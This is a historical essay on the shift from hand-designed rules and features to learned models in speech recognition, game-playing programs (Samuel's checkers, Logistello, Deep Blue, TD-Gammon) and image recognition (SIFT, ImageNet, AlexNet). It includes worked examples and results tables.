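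The methods then spread from speech to written language. Brill and Mooney credit speech research with much of this change. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, the linguist Bob Moore recalls that when he first heard Jelinek speak in 1984, he was sure the approach could not be useful. He began to change his mind about five years later, at meetings organised by DARPA and the field's main association. IBM had meanwhile built a French-to-English translation system from parallel texts, including Canadian parliamentary records, though none of its researchers spoke French. By the early 1990s, statistical methods were displacing hand-written rules across language research. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) describes this as a swing back to the data-driven outlook of the 1950s.

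By the end of the 1990s, ordinary personal computers could transcribe continuous speech well enough to be useful, with less understanding than Pierce had thought necessary.

### Deep networks replace the acoustic scores

Recognisers still had this basic design in 2009, though IBM had long since replaced the 200 symbols with a finer measure. Each state now had a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped curves that scored how well the current slice of sound fitted the state. Training set the shape of the curves, but engineers designed the features used to describe the sound. Typically, a program measured the energy in frequency bands spaced roughly as in human hearing, then compressed the measurements into a few dozen numbers.

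Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep neural network. The network took in several neighbouring slices of sound and estimated the probability of each hidden Markov state. The states, the pronunciation dictionary, the language model and the search could stay the same.

The network estimates P(state | sound), but the hidden Markov model uses P(sound | state), so the network's output needed adjusting. By Bayes' theorem, dividing the output by the state's frequency in the training data gives a score proportional to P(sound | state). Suppose the network gives silence a probability of 0.6 and part of a "sh" sound 0.3. If silence makes up 30% of the training data and that part of "sh" makes up 1%, the scores are 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 and 0.3 / 0.01 = 30, so the sound is 15 times as likely given that part of "sh" as it is given silence.

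Vanishing gradients made networks with many layers hard to train by backpropagation alone. The Toronto group therefore began with unsupervised pretraining, which uses recordings without transcripts:

1. Train one hidden layer to capture the regularities in the sound, so that the sound can be approximately reconstructed from the layer's output.
2. Fix the weights of that layer and train a second layer in the same way on its output.
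3. Repeat this for each further layer.
4. Add an output layer for the hidden Markov states and adjust all the weights by backpropagation, using labelled speech.

By the last step, the early layers already compute useful features, so backpropagation only has to refine them. Pretraining mattered less as labelled data grew and researchers found better ways to set the starting weights. Most later recognisers trained on plenty of transcribed speech did not use it.

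Transcripts give the words but not the state at each hundredth of a second, so researchers used an existing recogniser with Gaussian mixtures to label the states and trained the network that would replace it on those labels. The network could also predict the thousands of context-dependent states that the older systems had already grouped with decision trees.

Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft applied this design to telephone conversations in 2011, and George Dahl and colleagues applied it to voice search in a 2012 paper. Both groups found that it made fewer errors than Gaussian mixtures. Later in 2012, researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM jointly reported the same advantage on several tasks. The gain was unlikely to depend on one group's data or tuning, since four laboratories had found it.

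Other groups soon adopted the networks without giving up their older methods. Bell, McInnes and colleagues (2013) describe a University of Edinburgh recogniser that used deep networks both to replace the Gaussian scores and to supply features to a conventional model. It made 19% fewer word errors than the group's system from the previous year on the same test. Some of that gain came from a better language model based on word counts, not from the deep networks.

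Speech recognition turned to training in the 1970s and 1980s, when statistical models fitted to recordings and text replaced hand-written rules. Around 2010, deep networks replaced Gaussian mixtures and began to replace hand-made acoustic features. Deep learning can't explain the field's turn to training, which happened without it. Data, computing power and shared tests explain it better. The computer scientist Richard Sutton later cited speech recognition as a case of computation beating human knowledge, but the networks of 2012 still worked inside a structure that people had designed.

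End-to-end recognisers have since removed much of that structure. A single network learns from recordings paired with transcripts to turn sound into letters or pieces of words, so it needs neither a pronunciation dictionary nor labels for each slice of sound. One common training method adds up the probabilities of all the ways to line up the text with the recording, much as a hidden Markov model does for its paths. Many of these networks still take as input the sound's energy in frequency bands that engineers chose, though others learn directly from the sound wave.

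## How did game programs judge positions before 2000?

The best game programs of these decades, like the speech recognisers, combined parts that people designed with numbers that people or programs had tuned. The chess programs stored openings, but for most of the game they relied on search and a hand-made evaluation function rather than on an expert system's large set of rules from grandmasters. Search made many such rules unnecessary, because a program that looked far enough ahead to reach the loss of a piece didn't need a rule about the trap that led to it.

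Hand-written patterns and rules mattered more in games where search worked poorly. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) gives 8–10 continuations per position for checkers, 30–40 for chess and several hundred for backgammon, because two dice can fall in 21 ways and each roll allows about 20 moves. Looking four plies ahead means about 1.5 million positions in chess but 31 billion in backgammon. Go has roughly 250 legal moves in a typical position, and nobody had a quick way to tell who was ahead, so Go programs of the 1990s depended on large collections of hand-written patterns.

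### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel's 1959 program adjusted the weights of features that Samuel had defined. As in Mitchell's checkers example, the program took the target for each score from its own next turn, but it searched ahead from there, which usually made the target more reliable. If the target was higher than the original score, the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favour.

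Samuel fixed the weight of the piece advantage by hand because the program could otherwise have made its scores agree perfectly by measuring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board.

The program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game and adopted Alpha's if Alpha won. When Alpha had lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to try to get it out of a dead end. After 28 games, people who played the program described it as a better-than-average player, though its learning was erratic.

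The checkers program in Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) still relied heavily on search. By then it used alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that can't affect the choice. If the program has found a move that guarantees a score of +1, and then finds that the opponent can answer a second move in a way that leads to −7, it can drop the second move without checking the other replies. With eight moves per position and the best moves tried first, a ten-ply search examines about 66,000 positions instead of a billion. Samuel estimated that this would take five minutes instead of more than 1,000 hours.

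A weighted sum can't represent a feature that matters only in combination with others. In the 1967 paper, Samuel also tried an alternative, the signature table, which has a separate entry for every combination of values in a small group of features. Five features with three values each, for example, need 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 entries. Samuel had about 250,000 positions from masters' games on tape. He trained both methods on positions from this collection and counted how often each rated the master's move above the alternatives. Converted to percentages, his figures are 74% for the tables and 63% for the weighted sum, with almost no look-ahead.

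Samuel's program still played worse than the best players. In 1965, using a weighted sum, it lost all four games it played by mail against the world champion, W. F. Hellman, and drew one hurried game played in person. Samuel had consulted top players about features but found them "quite unable to express their immense knowledge of the game in words".

Samuel's signature tables eventually disappointed him. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he wrote that even players below master level had learned to steer the program into positions it handled badly. He called its improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign that the method was good, and now considered his failure to give it the experts' reasoning a serious omission. But the experts' difficulty in explaining their reasoning would have made that hard too. Chinook, the program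 that won the world checkers title in 1994, used deep search, stored endgames and a hand-tuned evaluation function. Its developers solved the game in 2007, proving that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

### Fitted evaluations in Othello

In Othello, played on an 8 × 8 board, a player captures a line of opposing discs by trapping it between two of their own. Iago, a strong Othello program of the early 1980s, judged positions with a formula whose weights its author, Paul Rosenbloom, had chosen by hand. Kai-Fu Lee and Sanjoy Mahajan followed Iago's basic design in their program BILL, then replaced the hand-tuned formula with one fitted to data.

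*A pattern classification approach to evaluation function learning* (1988) describes a method that starts with example positions labelled as wins or losses. The method measures the average of each feature in both groups and how the features vary together, then uses these figures to estimate the probability of winning from a new position. This avoids counting overlapping features twice, which a plain sum does and MYCIN's certainty factors could do. The program played considerably better with the fitted evaluation function than with the hand-tuned one, although people had still designed the features.

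An early version of Michael Buro's Logistello had a handful of features with hand-set weights. *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* (Buro, 2000) describes the final version, which had about 1.2 million fitted weights. Buro chose 11 kinds of pattern, such as diagonals, edges and corners, and the program learned values for the possible contents of each. A 3 × 3 corner has nine squares, each empty, black or white, so there are 3<sup>9</sup> = 19,683 possible corners. To score a position, Logistello looked up the values of the patterns on the board and added them up. It had separate values for 13 stages of the game.

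The training data were several million positions from games the program had played against itself. Buro labelled each position with its true value where the program could calculate it and with an approximation elsewhere, then fitted the weights by linear regression. The new weights improved play over an earlier statistical method by about as much as searching two plies deeper or using a computer ten times as fast.

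In August 1997 Logistello beat the world Othello champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0 on an ordinary PC. It used no neural network, and its evaluation was still a sum. But people had chosen only the shapes of the patterns and had not set the value of any particular corner.

### Deep Blue

Three months earlier, IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. According to Buro, Deep Blue's 512 special-purpose chips examined 200 million positions a second, over 1,000 times as many as Logistello. Kasparov examined one or two positions a second.

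The IBM team designed Deep Blue's evaluation features and built them into the chips. It set most of their values by hand, with advice from grandmasters, particularly Joel Benjamin, who played against the machine and pointed out what it misjudged. The team also used some automatic tuning, and had fitted weights in an earlier machine, Deep Thought, to masters' games, but such tuning was a minor part of the work. Buro writes that the match against Kasparov showed the power of brute-force search with only simple evaluation functions. "Simple" slightly understates the evaluation, since the chips scored a great many features, but each feature only crudely approximated what Kasparov could see at a glance.

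Deep Blue is therefore evidence for search rather than learning. Kasparov came within a point of drawing the match while looking at about a hundred million times fewer positions, so his judgement of each one must have been far better. The match can't show exactly how much search contributed, because the team had improved both Deep Blue's speed and its evaluation between its 1996 loss to Kasparov and the rematch. Six games are also too few to establish who was stronger, and Buro notes that many people still considered Kasparov the better player. Chess programs on ordinary computers now beat any human.

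### Backgammon by hand and by imitation

Backgammon programs couldn't search far ahead, so they had to judge positions well. In backgammon, two players race their pieces round a track of 24 points. A player who lands on a single opposing piece, called a blot, sends it back to the start, and two or more pieces on a point block the opponent. Winning before the opponent has removed any pieces is a gammon and scores double. Players can also double the stakes during the game.

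Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University built the backgammon program BKG by hand in the 1970s. Different stages of the game call for different weights in the scoring formula, and Berliner made the weights change gradually. If they change abruptly, the score jumps, and a program may choose a bad move to stay on the higher-scoring side of the boundary between stages. In its only public appearance, in 1979, BKG won a short match against the reigning world champion. Bill Robertie, a former world champion, later estimated that it would have lost an average of 0.3 to 0.4 points a game against the best players, so it was probably lucky with the dice in that match.

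Gerald Tesauro of IBM used backpropagation to train a neural network, Neurogammon, to imitate expert play from recorded backgammon games. Its input included the position of every piece and a few hand-made features for concepts that experts use. Neurogammon won the backgammon tournament at the 1989 Computer Olympiad and played at a strong intermediate level.

Both methods depended on what experts believed, and Tesauro points out that experts had come to reject many beliefs they once held almost unanimously.

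### How TD-Gammon learned

Tesauro's next program, TD-Gammon, learned by playing against itself. At every turn, the network scored each position it could reach and chose the best one for the side whose turn it was. It started with random weights, so the first games were aimless and could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 for competent players.

After each move, an algorithm called TD(λ), from Richard Sutton's work on temporal differences, changed the weights:

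w<sub>t+1</sub> − w<sub>t</sub> = α (Y<sub>t+1</sub> − Y<sub>t</sub>) × Σ<sub>k=1 to t</sub> λ<sup>t−k</sup> ∇<sub>w</sub>Y<sub>k</sub>

- w<sub>t</sub> stands for all the network's weights at move t, so the left side is the change in them.
- Y<sub>t</sub> is the network's estimate of the result from position t, for example White's chance of winning. The difference Y<sub>t+1</sub> − Y<sub>t</sub> is the error. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of Y<sub>t+1</sub>.
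- α is the learning rate, which Tesauro set to 0.1.
- ∇<sub>w</sub>Y<sub>k</sub>, the gradient, is how much the estimate for position k would change if each weight changed slightly. Backpropagation calculates it.
- λ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how strongly the error also corrects the estimates for earlier positions. The sum Σ runs over every position so far.

Suppose the estimates of White's chances in four successive positions are 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.40. The error at the fourth position is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, so the algorithm lowers the first three estimates. With λ at 0.7, the value Tesauro used, the third estimate gets the full correction, the second gets 0.7 of it and the first gets 0.7<sup>2</sup> = 0.49 of it.

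If λ is 0, each error changes only the latest estimate, moving it towards the next one. If λ is 1, each error also reaches all earlier positions at full strength. If White wins straight after the fourth position, the result is 1, and the errors that reach the first position are 0.05, 0.05, −0.20 and 0.60. They add up to 0.50, which is the result minus the first estimate. So with λ at 1 the network in effect learns directly from final results, including all the luck of the dice in between. With λ at 0 it avoids most of that luck but depends on the next estimate, which may be wrong. Values between 0 and 1 are a compromise between the two.

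The idea is close to Samuel's, since both programs learned from the difference between successive scores. But Samuel's program also had hand-made features, search, and a fixed intermediate goal of piece advantage, all of which the first backgammon networks lacked (Tesauro, 1992, *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*). Those networks received only the raw board, as 198 numbers recording where the pieces were and whose turn it was.

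### What self-play achieved

Tesauro tested the networks against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems that was typical of commercial software at the time. He estimated the figures for human players.

| Player | Source of its knowledge | Games won against Gammontool |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | None | 1% |
| Human beginner | | about 40% |
| Expert-trained network | Over 15,000 expert choices, raw board | 59.4% |
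| Neurogammon | Expert games and hand-made features | 65% |
| Self-play network, 40 hidden units | 200,000 games, raw board | 66.2% |
| Self-play network, 80 hidden units | Over 300,000 games, Neurogammon's features | 73% |
| Human expert | | about 75% |

The network with 40 hidden units, trained only on the raw board and its own games, matched Neurogammon over 10,000 games. It beat the best expert-trained network 55% to 45%. Unlike Samuel's program, it could find features for itself. Some of its hidden units came to measure things a player would recognise, such as the lead in the race or the prospects of an attack.

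Agreement with experts was a poor measure of playing strength. On 500 test positions, the expert-trained networks picked the expert's move more often than the self-play networks did, yet they lost to the self-play networks in actual games. Tesauro suggests that imitation led the expert-trained networks into the blocking positions experts like, which they then couldn't handle. A network that learns from its own games is at least trained on the positions its own style produces. The self-play networks were weak in pure races, but the Gammontool tests didn't reveal this because Gammontool played the rest of the game for both sides once the opposing pieces had passed each other.

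Adding Neurogammon's hand-made features took self-play well past Neurogammon. Tesauro's conference paper *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* reports that the larger network won nearly 60% of its games against the older program. The features can't take all the credit, since this network also had twice as many hidden units and had played more games. But Tesauro kept them in every version of TD-Gammon from 1.0 on, and these are the results of its matches against top players:

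| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Several leading players | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 (by 1995) | Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

These matches are too short to measure small differences. A gammon with the stakes at four is worth eight points, more than the margin in 1992. The later versions had also trained for longer and searched two plies, so the improvement did not come from self-play alone. Robertie's analysis of the moves is better evidence. He concluded that version 2.1 and the best players differed by only a few hundredths of a point per game.

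TD-Gammon also changed how backgammon experts played. For about 30 years, nearly all of them had opened with a risky single-piece advance after rolling 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1. TD-Gammon played out this move and a safer one thousands of times and rated the safer one higher. A few players tried the safer move and won, and by 1995 the old one had almost vanished from tournaments.

TD-Gammon played this well even though its estimates were often off by a tenth of a point and two good moves could differ by only a hundredth. The moves available in one position lead to similar boards, so the network makes about the same error on each, and the errors mostly cancel when it compares them. In one of Tesauro's examples, the true chances after two moves are 0.846 and 0.840. A network that estimates them at 0.719 and 0.621 underestimates both by more than a tenth but still picks the better move.

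### Did backgammon make it easy?

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, argued that Tesauro's success owed more to the game than to TD(λ). To test this, they trained a similar network by hill-climbing, about the crudest method available. They began with all 3,980 weights at zero, made a copy with small random changes, and had the two networks play each other. At first the copy had to win three games out of four. If it did, they moved the original's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's. The training used no backpropagation and no estimate of who was winning.

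After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a program that Tesauro had trained on experts' choices and released publicly. The researchers' best network won about 45%. When they repeated the run ten times with the same settings, only one network became competitive. All ten did once the researchers adjusted the difficulty of the challenge according to how often challengers succeeded.

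Pollack and Blair's explanation is that luck keeps the outcome of a backgammon game uncertain, so a program can learn from nearly every move. They played out positions from their own network's games and found that each side's chance of winning mostly stayed between 15% and 85% while the opposing pieces could still hit each other. The dice also force a program that plays itself into varied positions, and a game can't end in a draw, which two copies of a program might otherwise accept.

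In *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, Tesauro (1998) replied that the two results were not comparable. When he tested his 1992 networks against Pubeval, the one with as many hidden units as Pollack and Blair's won 55.7% of its games. He estimated that the gap between this and hill-climbing's 40–45% was about as large as the one between an average player and a world-class one. He also suspected that hill-climbing had learned only a weighted sum of the inputs, since it could not match Pubeval, which was a pair of weighted sums. When he repeated the hill-climbing experiment, the weights stayed so small that the hidden units responded almost in proportion to their input and so added nothing beyond what a weighted sum could do.

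The two accounts are fairly compatible. Tesauro had found that his networks first learned simple lessons such as "blots are bad", which a weighted sum can express and which are enough to beat a beginner. It seems that almost any method that keeps the changes that win games can learn that much from backgammon. Pollack and Blair's experiment doesn't explain the stronger play that came later, when the value of a point began to depend on where the other pieces stood. TD(λ) and backpropagation made a large difference to that later play.

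### Why chess and Go did not follow

Tesauro had expected trouble with games that have no dice. A program that plays against itself can repeat much the same game and develop a strategy that works only against itself, as researchers had already seen in checkers and Go. An untrained program's random moves may also repeat positions endlessly and never produce a result to learn from. Researchers could add randomness, for instance by varying the opening positions, but that solved only part of the problem.

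The evaluation itself is harder to learn in chess and Go than in backgammon. Moving one piece in backgammon usually changes the chance of winning only a little, whereas in chess it can turn a win into a loss. The worth of a chess piece or a Go stone also depends heavily on the pieces around it, so a program that uses a weighted sum of the raw board may play worse than a beginner, which leaves self-play without an easy first step. *What a Neural Network Can Learn about Othello* reports that even in Othello the method needed extra work on the network's design.

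Speed was another reason chess programs kept to simple formulas. A slower evaluation means a shallower search, and in the 1990s a neural network took far longer to run than a few sums and table look-ups. TD-Gammon could use one because it searched very little. Early experiments with TD(λ) in chess and Go were encouraging, but the resulting programs played far below the level of the best players. No Go program reached that level until AlphaGo, which combined much larger networks with search.

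## Why did deep learning win in image recognition in 2012?

In image recognition programs of the 2000s, as in the Othello program Logistello, people designed the features and a program fitted the weights that turned those features into an answer. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012, learned the features as well. Its rivals had already given up hand-written rules, but they still used features designed by people.

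Rule-based image interpreters date mostly from the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon wrote one, SPAM, with help from R1's author, John McDermott. It used rules about airport layout to decide which regions of an aerial photograph were runways and which were terminal buildings. A program like that needed new rules for every kind of scene. It also depended on an earlier stage to divide the picture into sensible regions, which was still an unsolved problem.

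### Hand-made features with a trained classifier

By 2010 the standard recogniser computed descriptions of many small patches of the image, pooled them into one long list of numbers, and passed the list to a trained classifier.

The usual description of a patch was SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform). At each of 16 × 16 points, SIFT measures how fast the brightness changes and in which direction. If the pixel to the left has a brightness of 50 and the one to the right 110, while those above and below are equally bright, the change is 60, in the horizontal direction. SIFT then divides the patch into 4 × 4 regions and adds up the changes in each of eight directions within each region. The result is 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers.

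SIFT uses the differences between pixels, which stay the same when the whole picture gets brighter by a fixed amount. Doubling the contrast doubles all 128 numbers, so SIFT scales the vector they form to a standard length. If an edge moves by a pixel or two, it usually stays in the same region and the numbers hardly change.

HOG (histograms of oriented gradients) applies the same idea to a grid over a whole object. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues) describes a version for traffic signs that divides a 40 × 40 image into 64 cells and counts the gradients in eight directions in each cell. It then adjusts for contrast in 49 overlapping blocks of four cells, which gives 49 × 4 × 8 = 1,568 numbers.

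A photograph can contain thousands of patches, but a classifier needs an input of fixed length. In the simplest form of pooling, a program first groups patches from the training images into typical kinds, then counts how many patches of each kind a photograph contains. Fisher vectors, a refinement used in several of the best contest entries, also record how the patches of each kind differ from the typical one. The classifier was often a linear support vector machine, which computes a weighted sum of the pooled numbers for each category.

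So data already determined the kinds of patch and the classifier's weights, but the later stages could only use what the patch descriptions preserved. Ordinary SIFT ignores colour, for example, so a team that wanted to use colour had to design another descriptor.

### ImageNet and its contest

Before ImageNet, researchers compared image-recognition programs on much smaller collections. The PASCAL VOC contest had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010. By August 2014, ImageNet had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). ImageNet's categories came from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific.

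ImageNet's builders found candidate images by searching the web for each category's name and synonyms, in English and in languages such as Chinese and Spanish. They then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to say whether each image showed the object, which is much easier than picking a name from a list of thousands. Several people judged each image, and more were needed for categories that people agree on less readily, such as "Burmese cat" compared with "cat". When the contest's organisers later checked 1,500 test images, they found five wrong labels.

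The yearly contest began in 2010 and used 1,000 categories. In 2012 the organizers provided 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 for tuning, and they scored programs on 100,000 test images whose labels they kept secret. The categories included 120 breeds of dog.

Each image had one official label, even if it showed a dog beside a bicycle. The contest therefore allowed five guesses per image. The top-5 error rate is the share of images for which none of the five guesses matches the official label. The top-1 error rate counts only the first guess. Guessing at random would give a top-5 error rate of 99.5%.

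The winning top-5 error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012, the best entry with hand-made features had an error of 26.2%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the organisers had replaced 90 categories with dog breeds for 2012. Still, progress with hand-made features appears to have slowed.

### AlexNet layer by layer

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes a network with eight layers of weights. Five are convolutional layers, which slide small patterns across their input as the Bell Labs digit readers did. The other three are fully connected, so every unit receives every output of the previous layer. The weight counts below follow from the published layer sizes.

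| Layer | Patterns or units | Inputs to each | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 | 11 × 11 pixels in 3 colours | 35,000 |
| 2, convolutional | 256 | 5 × 5 positions in 48 maps | 307,000 |
| 3, convolutional | 384 | 3 × 3 positions in 256 maps | 885,000 |
| 4, convolutional | 384 | 3 × 3 positions in 192 maps | 664,000 |
| 5, convolutional | 256 | 3 × 3 positions in 192 maps | 442,000 |
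| 6, fully connected | 4,096 | 9,216 outputs | 37.7 million |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 | 4,096 outputs | 16.8 million |
| 8, fully connected | 1,000 | 4,096 outputs | 4.1 million |

The input is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Layer 1 compares each of its 96 patterns with the image at steps of four pixels. This produces 96 maps, each showing where one pattern occurs. Layer 2 detects combinations of those patterns, and each later convolutional layer combines the patterns from the layer before it. After layers 1, 2 and 5, max pooling shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each 3 × 3 window. The last layer has one unit per category, and a function called softmax turns its outputs into probabilities that add up to 1.

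Because convolution reuses weights, the first five layers contain less than 4% of the network's roughly 61 million weights. Yet they mattered far more than that share suggests, since removing any one of the middle layers raised the top-1 error by about two percentage points.

Nobody specified which patterns layer 1 should detect. After training, many of the patterns were edges at various angles and widths, and others were blobs of colour. Training had produced something close to the directional brightness changes that SIFT's designers had chosen, and had added colour.

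Convolution still built knowledge of images into the network. Krizhevsky and colleagues argued that the network needed this prior knowledge because image recognition was too complex a task for even ImageNet to specify.

Training took 90 passes through the 1.2 million images and lasted five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which were made for video games. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so the team put half of the patterns on each and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. Layer 2 was not one of them, so each of its patterns receives only the 48 maps on its own card instead of all 96.

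### Rectified units, dropout and altered images

Most earlier networks used sigmoid units or the similar tanh units. Both weaken the error signal, most of all for large inputs, where their curves are nearly flat. AlexNet used rectified linear units, which output

f(x) = max(0, x)

A rectified unit outputs 0 for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged. Its slope is 1 for every positive input, however large, so the error signal doesn't shrink as it passes back through an active unit. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, a four-layer network with rectified units reached 25% training error six times faster than the same network with tanh units.

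A network with 61 million weights can memorise many of its training images. Krizhevsky and colleagues calculated that a label chosen from 1,000 categories supplies at most about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits, much less than one bit per weight.

Dropout was one remedy for overfitting. For each training image, the program set each unit's output in layers 6 and 7 to zero with a probability of one half. A unit therefore couldn't depend on particular other units and had to learn features that were useful in combination with many different sets of them. When the program classified new images, it used all the units and halved the outputs in those two layers to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed.

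The other remedy was data augmentation, which means altering training images without changing the right answer. The program shrank each photograph to 256 × 256 pixels, cut out a random 224 × 224 square and sometimes mirrored it. The team counted 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of each image, nearly all alike. The program also varied the colours slightly, as a change in the light would.

### The 15.3% entry and its extra data

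Accounts of 2012 usually compare AlexNet's error of 15.3% with 26.2% for the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that used Fisher vectors. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) rounds the figures to 15% and 26%. But the 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the whole ImageNet release of autumn 2011, with 15 million images in 22,000 categories.

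The Toronto team also entered a version that used only the contest's images. It averaged five networks and would still have won, with an error of 16.4%. Without the extra data, Toronto's lead over Tokyo was 9.8 percentage points instead of 10.9, or about 9,800 of the 100,000 test images. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test images. The 99.9% confidence intervals were far apart, at 16.0–16.8% for Toronto and 25.7–26.7% for Tokyo.

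Even a single network trained only on the contest's images had an error of 18.2%, eight points lower than Tokyo's. On the 2010 test images, the same design had an error of 17.0%, while the best published result with Fisher vectors was 25.7%.

Krizhevsky and colleagues measured how many percentage points several parts of the system took off the error. The last row uses the 2012 tuning images, and most of the other rows come from experiments on the 2010 contest.

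| Part | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| About twice as many patterns, on two cards instead of one | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Scaling down a unit's output when other patterns respond strongly at the same place | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Overlapping pooling windows | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Colour changes during training | over 1 | not given |
| Averaging over ten crops of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Averaging five networks | 2.6 | 1.8 |

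The top-5 gains add up to 5.8 points. Such effects aren't strictly additive, but the total is well short of the 9.8-point winning margin, so AlexNet would probably have won even with all of these parts removed. The paper gives no comparable figures for the parts that Krizhevsky and colleagues treated as essential. They wrote that the network overfitted substantially without dropout or without the random crops, but didn't say by how much. For rectified units, they measured training speed on a much smaller task. We therefore can't tell from the paper which of its methods mattered most.

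### Earlier networks on graphics cards

For two years before AlexNet, a group in Lugano, Switzerland, that included Dan Cireşan and Jürgen Schmidhuber had been beating hand-made features with deep networks run on graphics cards.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, trained plain neural networks, without convolution, on the 60,000 digits of the MNIST collection. They stretched and rotated the digits before each pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. The best network had 12 million weights and misclassified 35 of 10,000 test digits, an error of 0.35%. The previous record was 0.39%, from a more complicated method. Training took 114.5 hours on a graphics card and would have taken more than six months on an ordinary processor, because the card ran backpropagation about 40 times as fast.

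"Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition" (2010) concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Its experiment supports that conclusion for digits, since the algorithm was ordinary backpropagation with tanh units. But training on deformed images also mattered, and other researchers had developed that technique for digits years earlier.

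The group then moved to convolutional networks. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011), the MNIST error fell from 1.02% with two hidden layers to 0.35% with seven. Researchers had commonly believed that backpropagation alone could not train networks this deep.

Later in 2011 the group won a contest to recognise German traffic signs. The test set had 12,630 images of 43 kinds of sign.

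| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Lugano's group of convolutional networks | 99.46% |
| Best individual person | 99.22% |
| Average of 32 people | 98.84% |
| Sermanet and LeCun's convolutional network | 98.31% |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) on HOG features | 96.14% |
| Simple linear classifier on HOG features | 95.68% |

The Lugano team had included networks trained on HOG features in an earlier round, but dropped them for the final and added more networks that worked from pixels. The linear classifier's score shows how good hand-designed features were on a task this narrow. The score also depended on the details of those features, since two other versions of HOG got only 93.18% and 92.34% with the same classifier.

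Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) say in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* that people made twice as many errors as the networks, which is true of the average person. The best individual, whom Stallkamp and colleagues had picked from eight candidates, made about 99 errors, compared with 68 for the networks.

The 2012 paper, which appeared in February, months before AlexNet's win, also reports results on handwritten Chinese. Trained on 938,679 images of 3,755 characters, the networks had an error of 6.5%, compared with 10.01% for the best earlier method, which used designed features. On CIFAR-10, they cut the record error from 18.5% to 11.2%. Learned features had therefore already beaten designed ones on nearly a million images and on colour photographs, but neither dataset had both that many images and colour photographs. The images were also small, at 48 ×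 48 pixels for the characters and 32 × 32 for the photographs. AlexNet extended the result to large photographs in 1,000 categories.

### Why not earlier?

IEEE Spectrum attributes deep learning's win to images from the web and processors from the games industry. New training methods are the other possible explanation. The contest and the Lugano experiments allow a rough test of each factor.

Data alone can't have been enough, because every team in the contest had the same 1.2 million images, and those using hand-made features still had error rates near 26%. Training on more than ten times as many images also helped AlexNet only modestly. The ordinary version had an error rate of 18.2%, compared with 16.6% for a version that had an extra convolutional layer and was first trained on all 15 million ImageNet images.

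Learned features could lose their advantage when there was too little training data. The Lugano group also tested its networks on NORB, a set of toy photographs with only five different toys per category for training. Adding a fixed layer of hand-designed contrast filters cut the error from 4.71% to 2.53%. The same layer made little or no difference on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have thousands of varied examples per category. This suggests that hand-designed features make up for missing examples, and that ImageNet had enough examples to make such features unnecessary.

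Fast processors were not enough either. In 2011 the University of Amsterdam used a graphics card to train a support vector machine on colour SIFT features, and the system had a classification error of 31.0%. But AlexNet could hardly have existed without graphics cards. If an ordinary processor had been 40 times slower, as in the 2010 digit experiment, six days of training would have become eight months. That is a rough estimate, since the network and the cards were different, but it covers only one of seven networks and no failed attempts. Krizhevsky and colleagues said that even with the cards, memory and training time limited the size of their network.

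Graphics cards had also become much easier to program. Until 2007, researchers had to write their calculations as drawing operations. Some ran small networks this way in 2005, with modest gains in speed. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for its cards, and both the Lugano and Toronto groups relied on it.

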